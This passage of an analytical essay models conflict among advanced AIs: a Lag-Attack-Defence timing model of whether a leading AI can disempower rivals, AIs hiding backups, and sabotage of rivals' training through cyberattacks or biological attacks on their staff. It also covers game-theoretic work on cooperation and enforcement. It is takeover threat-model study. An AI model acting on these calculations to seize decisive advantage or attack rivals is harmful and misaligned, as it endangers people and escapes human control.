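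Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree about who would win. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into odds of victory, there are no earlier AI wars to learn from, and AIs can behave unpredictably in new situations. The two sides may also analyse evidence differently, and many humans may assume that AIs will always be docile. Two AIs would also have no earlier wars to learn from, but they might reason more alike, particularly if they were trained on the same data.

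Rapid improvement creates the power shifts that make deals hard to trust. Goldstein is most worried about sudden jumps in ability, since gradual change may leave time to bargain. He also points out that some deals would themselves shift power. For example, giving AIs even a limited right to improve themselves would make them stronger in the next negotiation. Fearon describes the same problem with strategic territory such as the Golan Heights, but notes that it leads to war only if even the smallest possible concession would cause a jump in strength. A and B could hand over chips a few at a time, but it is harder to see how they could do the same with a software breakthrough.

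His third concern is that a war between humans and AIs would be hard to limit. Human enemies can sometimes hold back without a formal agreement because both have cities, civilians and borders, and each expects the other to treat these as limits. Goldstein models the choice as a game. If both sides fight a limited war, each gets a payoff of 0.4. If both fight a total war, each gets 0.1. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. AIs may have no civilians or cities to threaten in return, so humans may have little reason to expect restraint from them.

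Two AIs would be much more alike. Both would have data centres, power supplies and stored copies, and they could come to treat attacks on backups, for example, as off limits. This would make their wars less destructive, but it could also make them last longer. A total war may at least produce a winner, whereas two AIs that never touch each other's backups could fight indefinitely. (How much suffering such a conflict might cause is a separate question, for the comparison of outcomes.)

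Some of Goldstein's remedies would also work differently among AIs. He suggests building AIs with a wide range of architectures to make it harder for them to unite against humans. But the same differences may also make it harder for AIs to make peace with one another. Limiting how fast AIs improve doesn't have this drawback, because smaller power shifts make deals easier to trust, whether AIs are bargaining with humans or with each other.

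Goldstein's paper doesn't predict that war among AIs would be permanent, and no formal result shows that it would be. The claim about several AIs in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* is only a conjecture. In the model behind it, an attempted takeover always succeeds, so a stalemate can't occur.

AIs' ability to copy themselves could prolong or shorten conflicts among them. An AI can hide backups, so an enemy that destroys 99 of its 100 data centres may not have eliminated it. A stored copy also needs hardly any electricity, so the minimum income needed to survive, in Hirshleifer's terms, would be very low, and an AI could survive on less than a human society could. But a winning AI could run copies of itself on captured chips almost at once, while human conquerors often have to govern people who hate them, so an AI's gains would strengthen it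 for further fighting sooner. Copies that share a goal are also unlikely to free-ride on one another, so free riding might not restrain them as it does groups of humans. Lasting conflict is more likely if AIs find it easier to hide backups than to capture each other's hardware.

Readable code could remove one cause of war. If A could inspect B's code and confirm that B was running it, B would have trouble bluffing about its abilities or its willingness to fight. But the code might also reveal how to defeat B, so an AI that expects its rival to exploit this knowledge has good reason to keep its code secret. Complete openness still wouldn't solve the power-shift problem, which arises even when A knows exactly how strong B will become.

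Rapid growth in AI capabilities makes war more likely but permanent war less likely. While AIs are improving quickly, a stalemate could end at any time because one side makes a breakthrough or the other attacks to prevent it. If improvement eventually slows as AIs approach physical limits, neither side can expect to pull far ahead, and a stalemate could last much longer, even if it consumed many resources. Permanent conflict is therefore more plausible among mature AIs than among the first powerful ones, provided that several AIs survive the rapid growth.

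## Whether a leading AI can win before its rivals can defend themselves

Several AIs can share power, or fight indefinitely, only if more than one of them survives the period of rapid growth. The first to become dangerous might disable the next before it has any defences, which is how a decisive advantage would produce a singleton. Whether it can do so is partly a question of timing, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worked out the timing in *The Polarity Problem*, a draft from 2023. (It seems to have remained a draft. The Center for AI Safety's *Simon Goldstein* page marks another of his papers as published, but not this one.)

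### The Lag-Attack-Defence model

The model has two AIs, a leader and a follower. Each goes through a takeoff, which begins when the AI comes into existence and ends once it pursues its goals autonomously and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence. It may or may not be superintelligent by then. An attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival with no defence in place. Four lengths of time matter:

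- takeoff time, which is the same for both AIs
- the lag between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's
- attack time, from the end of takeoff until an attack is complete
- defence time, from the end of takeoff until a defence is complete

If the clock starts with the leader's takeoff, its attack comes after takeoff time plus attack time. The follower starts late, so its defence is ready after the lag, takeoff time and defence time. The leader wins if

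takeoff + attack < lag + takeoff + defence,

which simplifies to

attack < lag + defence.

If both AIs take equally long to complete takeoff, the length of takeoff doesn't affect which one wins, whether it is one week or ten years. If their takeoffs differ in length, the difference adds to the leader's head start or subtracts from it. For example, if a careful developer's AI starts 15 days before a careless rival's but needs 60 days to the rival's 40, it finishes five days after the rival.

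Bostrom thinks the shape of the takeoff matters too. In an example that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a takeoff lasts a year and the leader is six months ahead. Each AI progresses slowly for nine months, until it reaches a crossover point, and then needs only three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader reaches strong superintelligence three months before the follower reaches the crossover, and Bostrom concludes that the leader has a decisive advantage. The Lag-Attack-Defence model includes the six-month lead but not the shape of the takeoff. In the model, an attack succeeds if and only if the target is undefended, however much stronger the attacker is. Bostrom's view and the model therefore give different results only if the follower has completed a defence that a far stronger leader could break.

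Under this formula, if attacking and defending take equally long, the leader wins however small the follower's lag. The follower survives only if its defence takes less time than the leader's attack and the difference is greater than the lag.

### Two cases in numbers

Nobody knows these durations, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give each one a normal distribution, or bell curve, whose standard deviation measures how far the true value is likely to be from the mean. They give no units, but days are convenient.

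The leader's margin is lag + defence − attack, and the leader wins if it is above zero. The mean margin is the mean lag plus the mean defence time minus the mean attack time. If the three durations are independent, the margin's standard deviation is the square root of the sum of their variances.

| | Lag | Attack | Defence | Margin | Chance of a single winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lag, quick attack | 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | 57 ± 3.3 | almost 1 |
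| Short lag, slow attack | 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | −12 ± 4.4 | about 0.003 |

In the second case the mean margin is 15 + 3 − 30 = −12, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 1² + 3²) = √19 ≈ 4.36. The leader wins only if the margin is above zero, which is 12/4.36 ≈ 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, so its probability of winning is about 0.003. In the first case zero is about 17 standard deviations below the mean, so the leader is practically certain to win.

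Both results are so lopsided partly because the standard deviations are small. If the means of the second case stay the same but the lag and the attack each have a standard deviation of 10 days, the margin becomes −12 ± 14.2 days, and the leader's chance of winning rises from 0.3% to about 20%. The real uncertainty about AIs that don't exist yet is presumably even wider.

A cruder method requires only guesses about which duration is longest. The leader must win if an attack takes less time than a defence, or less time than the lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects the lag to last months and attacks and defences to take days, with defences about twice as fast as attacks. They suggest that this person might assign a 92% probability to the cases in which the leader must win. In the other 8%, an attack takes longer than either the lag or a defence, but the leader could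 still win if the attack takes less time than the two combined.

Slowing both AIs down can save the follower if defence is faster than attack. In one of the draft's examples, an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50, and the follower starts 51 days after the leader, so the leader wins by one day. If a shortage of resources makes both attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days, but the follower's defence is ready after 126 days (51 + 75), before the attack is complete.

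By the same arithmetic, the follower is worse off if both AIs work faster. At ten times the speed, the attack takes 10 days, while the follower is still 51 days behind and needs 5 more to defend itself. The more capable AIs are when they finish takeoff, the more a lag of a few weeks matters, unless whatever makes them faster also shortens the lag.

### When attacking is worth the risk

So far the leader attacks as soon as it can. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein next suppose that each AI compares the expected value of its options. Say the leader values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 40. If *p* is its chance of winning, it attacks when

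100*p* + 40(1 − *p*) > 60,

or when *p* is above one third. In general, it attacks if the odds of success are greater than what it would lose by failing divided by what it would gain by winning, both compared with peace. An AI that is 92% sure of victory has odds of 11.5 to 1. Victory gains it 40 here, so a failed attack would have to cost it 460 to put it off.

If a failed attack would leave an AI no worse off, any chance of success is reason enough to attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore want failure to harm the attacker, perhaps because other AIs would retaliate or stop trading with it. They also suggest making victory less attractive. For example, an AI that cares little about the distant future may find controlling the world alone hardly better than sharing it. They think such changes to AIs' beliefs and values may be more feasible than changing how long attacks and defences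 take.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also suggest keeping AIs ignorant of each other's capabilities, so that a leader is less confident of winning. Fearon argues that private information causes wars, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein explain that information prevents wars by helping the two sides reach a bargain, and they assume that the AIs can't bargain. If that assumption is wrong, keeping AIs ignorant could cause a war.

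The follower nearly always defends, because being disabled is far worse for it than any other outcome. But the draft assumes defence takes almost no resources. If an AI thinks an attack is 10% likely and its defence has a 5% chance of being ready in time, defending improves its chance of survival by only half a percentage point. It might choose not to defend itself if doing so took even 1% of its resources.

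Allowing both AIs to attack or defend changes little. If the leader defends, the follower's attack succeeds only if the follower's lag plus its attack time is shorter than the leader's defence time. The leader has little reason to defend first, because both AIs survive and remain hostile whether the leader's attack fails or its defence succeeds.

That seems right even if the game goes on for another round. In the second numerical case, the leader's attack fails on day 30, counting from the end of its takeoff, and it can have a defence ready by day 33. The follower finishes its takeoff on day 15 and its defence on day 18, so it can't complete an attack before day 48. The leader's defence is always ready before the follower can complete an attack, by exactly the length of the lag, provided the failed attack didn't use up resources the leader needed for defence.

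### Not knowing who is ahead

Attacking is riskier for an AI that doesn't know whether it is the leader. If it is behind, its attack will probably fail. It is also more likely to be attacked, and it will have no defence because it spent its time preparing to strike. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that doubt about which AI leads pushes every AI towards defence, and that increasing this doubt would make a multipolar outcome more likely.

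How strongly it pushes depends on whether a follower's defence would be ready in time. Suppose an AI values victory at 100, any standoff at 60 and being disabled at 0. It thinks its rival will attack with 90% probability and defend otherwise. Assume a leader that defends is always safe from a follower's attack.

If followers can defend in time in 90% of cases, the calculation goes like this:

- If the AI is ahead, attacking wins 91% of the time: always when the rival has left itself undefended, and one time in ten when it hasn't. Compared with defending, this is worth 0.91 × 40 ≈ 36.
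- If the AI is behind, attacking means giving up a defence that would have saved it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This costs it 0.81 × 60 ≈ 49.

An AI should attack only if it is more than about 57% sure that it leads. But if followers can defend in time in only 10% of cases, the threshold falls to 12%, because a follower loses little by neglecting a defence that would probably come too late. Doubt about who leads therefore does least to deter an attack when a leader is most likely to win.

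An AI may also be able to infer its position from its own survival. If a follower lags the leader by 60 days and an attack takes six days, an attacking leader would disable the follower 54 days before the follower's takeoff ended. An AI that completes its takeoff unharmed can conclude that it is probably ahead, or that the leader chose not to attack.

### More than two AIs

Each extra rival adds another race the leader has to win. If the leader has a 92% chance of winning each race and the races are independent, its chance of winning them all is about 66% with five rivals and 43% with ten. It also has to divide its resources among several attacks, so each takes longer. And since any of the others might attack, going without a defence is more dangerous than with a single rival.

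However, the races might not be independent. If ten AIs run on the same software and share a flaw, one attack could work on all of them, and the leader's chance would stay close to 92%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore favour a population of AIs with different vulnerabilities. They also expect more developers to narrow the gaps between successive AIs, so that the nearest rival would be less far behind the leader.

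The many-agent version of the model counts disabling four rivals out of five as a failure, no better than disabling none. This probably understates the leader's chances, because a real leader might capture the four rivals' computers and be much stronger when it attacked the fifth. On the other hand, the AIs in the model defend themselves separately, whereas real ones could share a defence as soon as any of them found one that worked.

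In every version of the model, a completed defence works permanently against everyone. This may be the assumption that matters most for the follower, because a leader that keeps improving could learn to breach the defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that if the chance of success depended on relative strength, the shape of the takeoff would matter after all.

They defend their assumption that the AIs won't bargain by citing the commitment problem, in which a leader could take concessions and then attack anyway. But they accept that a leader with a lot to gain from trade might keep its word, which would leave power divided.

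### How fast the leader must improve

Millidge has a condition for cases where relative strength does decide the matter. A leader hoping for a decisive advantage must double its capability in much less time than its nearest rival needs to catch up. If both follow the same path and capability doubles at regular intervals, the leader's advantage is

2^(gap / doubling time).

A leader four months ahead of its rival is 1.3 times as capable if capability doubles every year, twice as capable if it doubles every four months, 16 times as capable if it doubles every month, and more than 100,000 times as capable if it doubles every week.

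Earlier writers assumed that AIs might double their capability in hours or even seconds, because computer chips perform billions of operations a second. Millidge points out that current models produce at most a few thousand tokens (short pieces of text) a second, and that training a successor commonly takes three to six months. At that pace, a leader four months ahead might manage one extra generation. Improvements that don't require retraining, such as better software around the model or learning on the job, could come much faster, though nobody knows how far they could go.

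Whether a leading AI's advantage in capability grows or shrinks depends on whether its research speeds up faster than the problems get harder. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes four months and each doubling also doubles the speed of research. If each doubling requires three times as much work as the one before, the next two take six and nine months. A leader with a four-month head start is twice as capable as its rival at month 4, but only about 1.4 times as capable at month 19. If each doubling requires only one and a half times as much work, the next two take 3 and 2.25 months, and its lead in capability grows from 2 times at month 4 to about 4 times at month 11.

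Millidge thinks the circumstantial evidence points to diminishing returns. Developers have to multiply the resources they put into training for each constant reduction in a model's errors. Algorithms seem to have improved by a roughly constant percentage each year even though the number of people working on them grew rapidly. Moore's law is a counterexample, since computing power grew exponentially for decades while investment, as far as he knows, did not grow as fast. He acknowledges that none of this evidence measures what would happen if AIs did the research themselves.

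The Lag-Attack-Defence model doesn't include doubling time, but doubling time affects the result indirectly, because an AI that improves quickly after takeoff will probably need less time to prepare an attack. If an attack takes less time than the lag, the leader wins before its rival has finished taking off, even if the leader isn't thousands of times more capable.

### How far ahead leaders are now

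Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. It had earlier estimated three months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and data from June, and found that the open model GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, though the best closed model was further ahead.

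The gap is wider in the skills most relevant to an attack. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3, the leading open model for cyber capabilities in October 2026, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and suggests that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, although some of the difference may come from outside companies running the open models poorly.

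A leading company's nearest rival is often another company with closed models, and the gaps between such companies seem to be shorter. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reports that the top model on Epoch's index has changed 17 times since February 2024, with models staying on top for a median of about seven weeks. Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, counts only 12 changes between companies, so some of the 17 must have been a company overtaking its own earlier model. A rival that takes the lead after seven weeks has needed at most seven weeks to catch up.

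Putting these gaps into the model as lags shows how long an attack could take and still succeed:

| Lag | If defence takes 3 days | If defence takes 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 52 days | 109 days |
| Four months | 125 days | 182 days |
| Six and a half months | 201 days | 258 days |

By this standard, the leader in the present race is far ahead, because a follower seven weeks behind survives only if a decisive attack takes at least that long. Millidge thinks a leader might sabotage a rival's training through a cyberattack, which he regards as the quickest route. Such an attack could easily take less than seven weeks. He thinks a biological attack on a rival's staff might take weeks to months to prepare.

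But the gap in test scores between two public models may differ from the lag between two takeoffs. If the last step to a dangerous AI is a sudden jump, the second developer to make it could be much further behind than its test scores suggest. If the step is gradual and everyone knows how to take it, the lag could be shorter.

Public release dates can also hide a private lead. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that when Anthropic announced in April that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities autonomously, selected partners were already using the model to find and fix bugs before its public release. If a leader holds each model back for three months and its rival for only one, the real lead is two months longer than the release dates imply. If the rival holds its models back longer, the release dates overstate the lead.

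### Attack and defence in software

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that a cyberattack probably takes less time than a defence, at least when both sides invest little. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, so the defender is safe only once it has found them all. Suppose a program has 20 flaws and each side finds one at random. The attack works 95% of the time, because both sides find the same flaw only one time in 20. If each side finds 19, the attack still works 95% of the time, because it fails only if both missed the same one.

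This is why the balance could tip towards defence as investment grows, an effect that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein take from work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe. It could tip earlier if some flaws are easier to find than others. If attacker and defender discover flaws in the same order, a defender that starts a little sooner will have fixed every flaw the attacker knows about. Developers could provide this head start by having AIs find and repair flaws before a hostile AI exists. Millidge thinks the balance in cybersecurity generally favours defence, a more optimistic view than the one in the draft, but he suspects a superintelligence would be very good at attacking.

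AIs already seem to be finding many flaws. Epoch AI reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before Mythos. This helps defenders if they repair the flaws promptly. Open models also lag the best closed models by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, which gives defenders with access to the closed models time to search before everyone has comparable tools. But attackers can also learn where to look from disclosures, and organisations can take months to install a repair.

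The number of disclosures doesn't measure how long an attack or a defence takes. Breaking into a rival's computers also isn't enough to win in the model, because the attack has to disempower the rival permanently. An AI might get into a rival's main data centre within hours but need months to find every backup, and in that time the rival could restore itself from a copy and start to build a defence.

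## Whether enforcement arises without foresight

If several powerful AIs survive the period of rapid growth, they may need a way to enforce rules before any of them has the foresight to design one. For more than forty years, researchers have studied whether selection or trial-and-error learning can produce enforcement without a plan, first in simulated populations and more recently in neural networks.

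### Reciprocity among egoists

Robert Axelrod (1984) argued that cooperation needs neither friendship nor foresight. When agents meet repeatedly, those that return both favours and injuries can earn more than those that always defect. If successful strategies spread, so does reciprocity, even when no agent understands why it works.

Part of Axelrod's evidence comes from a tournament in which computer programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The simplest program, tit for tat, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Axelrod then held a larger tournament with 62 entries from experts and computer hobbyists, and tit for tat won again, as he recounts on his *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site*.

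In *The evolution of cooperation*, Axelrod explains that tit for tat is never the first to defect, retaliates when provoked, forgives, and is easy for opponents to understand. It can't outscore its opponent in any match. It won overall because so many of its matches settled into mutual cooperation, while more aggressive programs lowered each other's scores.

The tournaments are weak evidence about foresight, because people wrote the programs and presumably thought about how opponents would respond. Axelrod's analysis of whole populations is more relevant. With the payoffs from the earlier example (5 for cheating a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being cheated), and each round counting 0.9 times as much as the one before, two permanent defectors who meet earn a total of 10 each. An agent that plays tit for tat among defectors is cheated in the first round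 and defects from then on, so it earns 9 and dies out.

Two tit-for-tat agents, however, earn 30 each when they meet. If a share *p* of their meetings are with each other, they earn 30*p* + 9(1 − *p*) on average, which exceeds the 10 that defectors earn from one another once *p* is above 1/21, or just under 5%. A small cluster of tit-for-tat agents can therefore take over a population of defectors. A cluster of defectors can't take over a tit-for-tat population in the same way, because a defector earns 14 from a tit-for-tat agent and 10 from another defector, while tit-for-tat agents earn 30 from one another. AIs from the same developer might form a tit-for-tat cluster without meaning to.

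Reciprocity also needs agents to recognise each other. In the trenches of the First World War, the same small units faced each other for long periods, and many came to hold their fire despite their commanders' orders. Axelrod uses this "live and let live" system to show that enemies can cooperate. It is weaker evidence about foresight, since soldiers can think ahead. Soldiers could also easily identify the enemy in the opposite trench, whereas an AI that could cheat a partner and come back under a new name would never face retaliation, however often the two met.

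### Mistakes and slow drift

Tit for tat copes badly with accidents. If A defects by mistake, B retaliates in the next round, and the two then take turns defecting. Each averages 2.5 a round, down from 3. Another accident may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. Over a very long game, each averages only 2.25, no matter how rare the accidents are.

A more forgiving agent does better. If agents are very patient, one that ignores a third of all defections can still deter cheating. A cheat gains 2 in the round when it defects. If it then returns to cooperating, it has a two-thirds chance of losing 3 in the next round, an expected loss of 2 that just cancels the gain.

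In 1993, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed another remedy called win-stay, lose-shift. The agent repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0. If A defects by mistake, both agents defect in the next round and cooperate again in the round after. But a permanent defector alternates between payoffs of 5 and 1 against this strategy, averaging 3, so with these payoffs it does at least as well as a cooperator.

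A population of reciprocators can also lose its defences by chance. While nobody defects, an agent that always cooperates earns as much as one that plays tit for tat, so unconditional cooperators can become common. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the last, a defector earns 50 from an unconditional cooperator. Once such cooperators make up more than about 44% of the population, a defector earns more than anyone else. Reciprocators may recover after the defectors run out of unconditional cooperators to exploit, but only if enough reciprocators are left.

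These problems weaken Axelrod's argument as a reason to expect lasting peace among AIs, though they don't refute it. Selection can lead a population to cooperate and later to stop cooperating.

### The norms game

Tit for tat works less well in large groups. If one of twenty AIs breaks a treaty and the rest retaliate by breaking it too, they hurt each other as well as the offender, and some may mistake the retaliation for cheating. Punishing only the offender would be better.

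Axelrod studied this kind of punishment in 1986 with a simulation that Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*. Twenty players take turns deciding whether to defect. A defector gains 3 and each of the other 19 players loses 1, so the group loses 16 in total. Before deciding, the player learns the randomly drawn probability that each other player will see a defection. Anyone who sees a defection can punish it. Each punishment takes 9 from the defector and 2 from the punisher.

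Each player has two traits. Its boldness is the highest risk of exposure at which it will still defect, and its vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a defection it sees. After four rounds, the players that did much better than average leave two copies of themselves, those that did much worse leave none, and the rest leave one. Random mutations occasionally change the traits, and the players don't plan anything.

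Deterrence is easy in this game. If each of the 19 others has an even chance of seeing a defection, and *v* is their average vengefulness, a defector can expect to lose

19 × 0.5 × 9 × *v* = 85.5*v*.

The expected loss exceeds the gain of 3 when *v* is above about 3.5%. A single player that always punishes what it sees would be enough, because it would make the expected loss 4.5.

Punishment is hard to sustain because it lowers the punisher's own score. Suppose ten players defect in a round and a punisher sees half of them. Punishing them loses it 10 units, while a player that ignores them avoids this loss. The defections harm both players equally, and both benefit equally if the punishment deters anyone. Benefiting from punishment while leaving others to carry it out is called second-order free riding. Selection favours it here, so vengefulness declines until defecting is advantageous again.

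Axelrod ran the simulation five times for 100 generations each and got three quite different outcomes. He nevertheless concluded that the norm against defecting would collapse in the long run. Galan and Izquierdo ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations and found that he was right. In a simplified mathematical version of the game, the only stable state is one where everybody always defects and nobody punishes.

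### Punishing those who don't punish

As a solution, Axelrod proposed a metanorm, a rule that players should also punish anyone who sees a defection and does not punish it. The punished player again loses 9 and the punisher loses 2. In all five of his runs with the metanorm, the norm against defecting became established.

Galan and Izquierdo found the same result after 100 generations. But when they let the simulation continue, the norm usually collapsed.

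The collapse happens because enforcement works too well. When boldness is very low, players defect only when almost nobody is likely to see them. In the model, a witness who doesn't punish a defection is as hard to spot as the defection was, so it risks little by doing nothing. Punishing then lowers the punisher's payoff and brings it almost no benefit, so less vengeful players become more common. If nobody defects for a while, vengefulness doesn't affect payoffs and can fall by chance. When bold players appear again, too few others may be willing to punish them.

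Galan and Izquierdo tried several changes to the model:

| Change | What happened to the norm |
|---|---|
| Mutations a tenth as common | It collapsed much sooner |
| Penalty and cost for letting a defection pass both cut to a tenth | It collapsed quickly and did not recover |
| Gain from defecting raised from 3 to 10 | It held in almost all runs |
| A different rule for which players leave copies | It often collapsed sooner, and almost always under one of the rules |

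The third result is counterintuitive. A bigger temptation to defect leads to somewhat more defection, which gives punishers more chances to catch players that shirk. A norm may therefore last longer if agents keep testing it. Powerful AIs that had kept a treaty for many years could lose their willingness to enforce it, and nobody would find out until one of them broke it.

The players have no foresight, but enforcement arose in large part because of how Axelrod designed the game. He let players punish selectively and made the penalties far larger than the gain from defecting. In a single round, a player could gain 3 by defecting, lose up to 171 for doing so, and lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. He also used one trait for both kinds of punishment, so a player that punished defectors automatically punished shirkers, the players who failed to punish defectors. If the two traits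 could vary separately, a player could do better by punishing defectors and ignoring shirkers. Galan and Izquierdo think the norm would then be unlikely to last.

A designer could supply these conditions. *Establishing norms with metanorms in distributed computational systems* (Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) examines Axelrod's model for use in computer systems that have no central authority. But if a designer has to set the penalties, the designer is providing foresight that the agents don't have.

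### Punishment can enforce almost anything

Punishment might also become stable and sustain behaviour that helps nobody. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson showed in 1992 that almost any behaviour can become stable if agents punish both offenders and anyone who fails to punish them, and the penalties are large enough.

Axelrod's numbers can illustrate this. Suppose twenty AIs that can all see each other follow a rule that each must destroy one unit of its own resources every round. An AI that refuses saves 1 unit but loses 171, because the other 19 each punish it. An AI that declines to punish the one that refused saves 2 units but loses 162, because the remaining 18 punish it. Every AI would be better off without the rule, but none gains by being the first to ignore it.

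Enforcement could therefore keep a conflict going. If a group of AIs punishes any member that disarms or makes peace with an outsider, the members may keep arming long after the original reason has gone, even if none of them wants this, because no single member can stop it.

Boyd and Richerson also found that punishers can survive without a metanorm, coexisting with free riders, if one agent gains more from everyone's cooperation than it loses by coercing all the others. This condition is more likely to hold when a few AIs each own a large share of the world than when ten billion each own a tiny one. A power that owns a third of everything might find it worthwhile to police the rest alone, but it would have little reason to enforce rules against itself.

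Competition between groups could help remove wasteful rules, because a group that destroys its own resources grows more slowly than one that doesn't. This process takes many groups and a long time. If all the powerful AIs belong to one group, no better-run rival exists to replace it.

### Selection for refusing peace

Selection can also change which settlements agents accept. The explanations for war discussed earlier assume that each side tries to get as much as it can for itself, but selection often rewards doing better than others. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (2015), by the economists Kai Konrad and Florian Morath, examines how this affects the choice between war and peace.

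In the model, players meet in random pairs, and each pair can either accept a given division of a prize or fight over it. If they fight, each spends resources, and its chance of winning depends on how much it spends and how strong it is. Suppose the prize is 100 units and the players are equally strong and care only about their own payoffs. In a fight, each spends 25 units and has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth 50 − 25 = 25 units to each. Each therefore accepts any division that gives it at least 25 units.

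Konrad and Morath then let strategies spread when they earn more than the rest of the population does. With *n* equally strong players, both the amount that each spends in a fight and the smallest share it will accept rise to 25*n*/(*n* − 1):

| Players in the population | Smallest share a player accepts | Value of a fight to each side |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 0 |
| 4 | 33 | 17 |
| 10 | 28 | 22 |
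| Very many | about 25 | about 25 |

With four players, a player offered 30 refuses, although it can expect only about 17 from a fight. Refusing lowers its own payoff by 13 and its opponent's by 53. The average payoff of the other three players falls by about 18, so the player that refused gains relative to that average. With two players, only an equal split avoids a fight, and the fight destroys value equal to the whole prize.

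Differences in strength shift the range of acceptable deals. In a population of four, a player twice as strong as its opponent rejects an equal split and insists on about 52 units. If it cared only about its own payoff, it would accept 44.

Konrad and Morath point to experiments in which people behave somewhat like this. In one, the stronger player often turned down an equal split even though fighting left them with less. In another, equally strong players rejected a 30–70 split, although fighting reduced both players' expected payoffs to about 12.

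The model leaves out private information and broken promises, so it adds a separate cause of war to those that Fearon considered. This cause is most worrying when there are few AIs, because hurting one rival then has a large effect on the average. Konrad and Morath suggest that governments might go through such selection if successful ones keep their methods and unsuccessful ones lose office or try something new. AIs could go through it too if developers copy whichever AI is ahead. If developers instead kept every AI that earned enough, regardless of how the others did, this pressure towards war would disappear.

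### Agents that learn, and agents that shape learning

Most of the evidence about trained agents comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. Two agents that learn independently in a social dilemma often end up defecting. Defecting earns a higher reward in the current round whatever the other agent does, and each agent treats the other as part of its surroundings, without taking into account that the other will learn from its behaviour. The fuel-pricing algorithms in Germany show that learning can also lead to cooperation, but this seems to need favourable conditions.

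*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways researchers have tried to solve this problem through opponent shaping, which gives an agent foresight about another's learning. In the first, the agent calculates how its behaviour will change the opponent's next learning step. This requires assuming that it knows the opponent's learning rule, and the assumption fails if the opponent is making the same calculation. In the second, the agent learns slowly, over a period that includes many of the opponent's learning steps, and finds out by experience which behaviour teaches the opponent to cooperate. This avoids guessing the rule, but the experimenter has to decide in advance which agents learn quickly and which learn slowly.

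Shaping doesn't automatically produce fairness. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that let one player fix the relationship between the two players' payoffs. One example uses the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose A cooperates

- with probability 11/13 after both cooperated
- with probability 1/2 after B cheated it
- with probability 7/26 after it cheated B
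- never after both defected.

B soon gets 1 a round if it always defects, but averages about 1.9 if it always cooperates, in which case A averages about 3.7. An opponent that learns from its own payoffs will therefore learn to cooperate. A is enforcing cooperation, but using it to extort three quarters of the combined gains over mutual defection.

### An agent that learns to enforce equality

In *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (2025), McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues used the same mathematics to train an agent that enforces equal payoffs. Roughly, this "enforcer" learns to cancel any advantage the opponent's move created in the previous round. It doesn't need the opponent's agreement or any outside authority.

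The enforcer started with a random strategy that other agents could easily exploit. It then played 100 opponents in turn, each with a randomly chosen fixed strategy, in games averaging 100 rounds. By the end it had learned a strategy very close to tit for tat. Whatever an opponent did, the two agents earned nearly the same, from about 1 each if both defected to 3 each if both cooperated, so an opponent could raise its own payoff only by raising the enforcer's too.

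The enforcer also succeeded in a game where the most generous action wasn't the best one. Each agent could give up 1 unit to give its partner 3, or give up 2.5 to give its partner 4. Each ended up with 2 units if both chose the smaller gift and 1.5 if both chose the larger. The enforcer's strategy led a selfish opponent to choose the smaller gift, which was better for both.

In a harder test, many empty rounds separated the rounds that affected payoffs, and the opponent was itself a selfish learner. Average payoffs over 100 runs rose slowly. In some runs the opponent failed to learn to cooperate even though the enforcer had already made cooperation its most profitable choice. Incentives to cooperate are therefore not always enough, because the other agent still has to discover them.

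The enforcer learned how to enforce equality, but the researchers chose equality as its goal. Its training did not reward it for earning more. The researchers also tried a goal under which it would bear a larger share of any shortfall than its opponent, and the method doesn't restrict them to fair goals. The experiment therefore doesn't show that self-interested AIs would become enforcers by themselves. It also wouldn't help if they all did, because two enforcers that cared only about equality would have no preference between 1 each and 3 each. McAvoy and colleagues rely on the opponent's selfishness to raise both payoffs.

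The experiments are better evidence that a planner wouldn't have to control every AI. One developer could train its own AI this way, and other developers' AIs might learn to cooperate with it. But the experiments used very simple games with only two agents at a time.

### Cooperation through mutual extortion

Weis and colleagues trained small neural networks to increase only their own rewards in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1.

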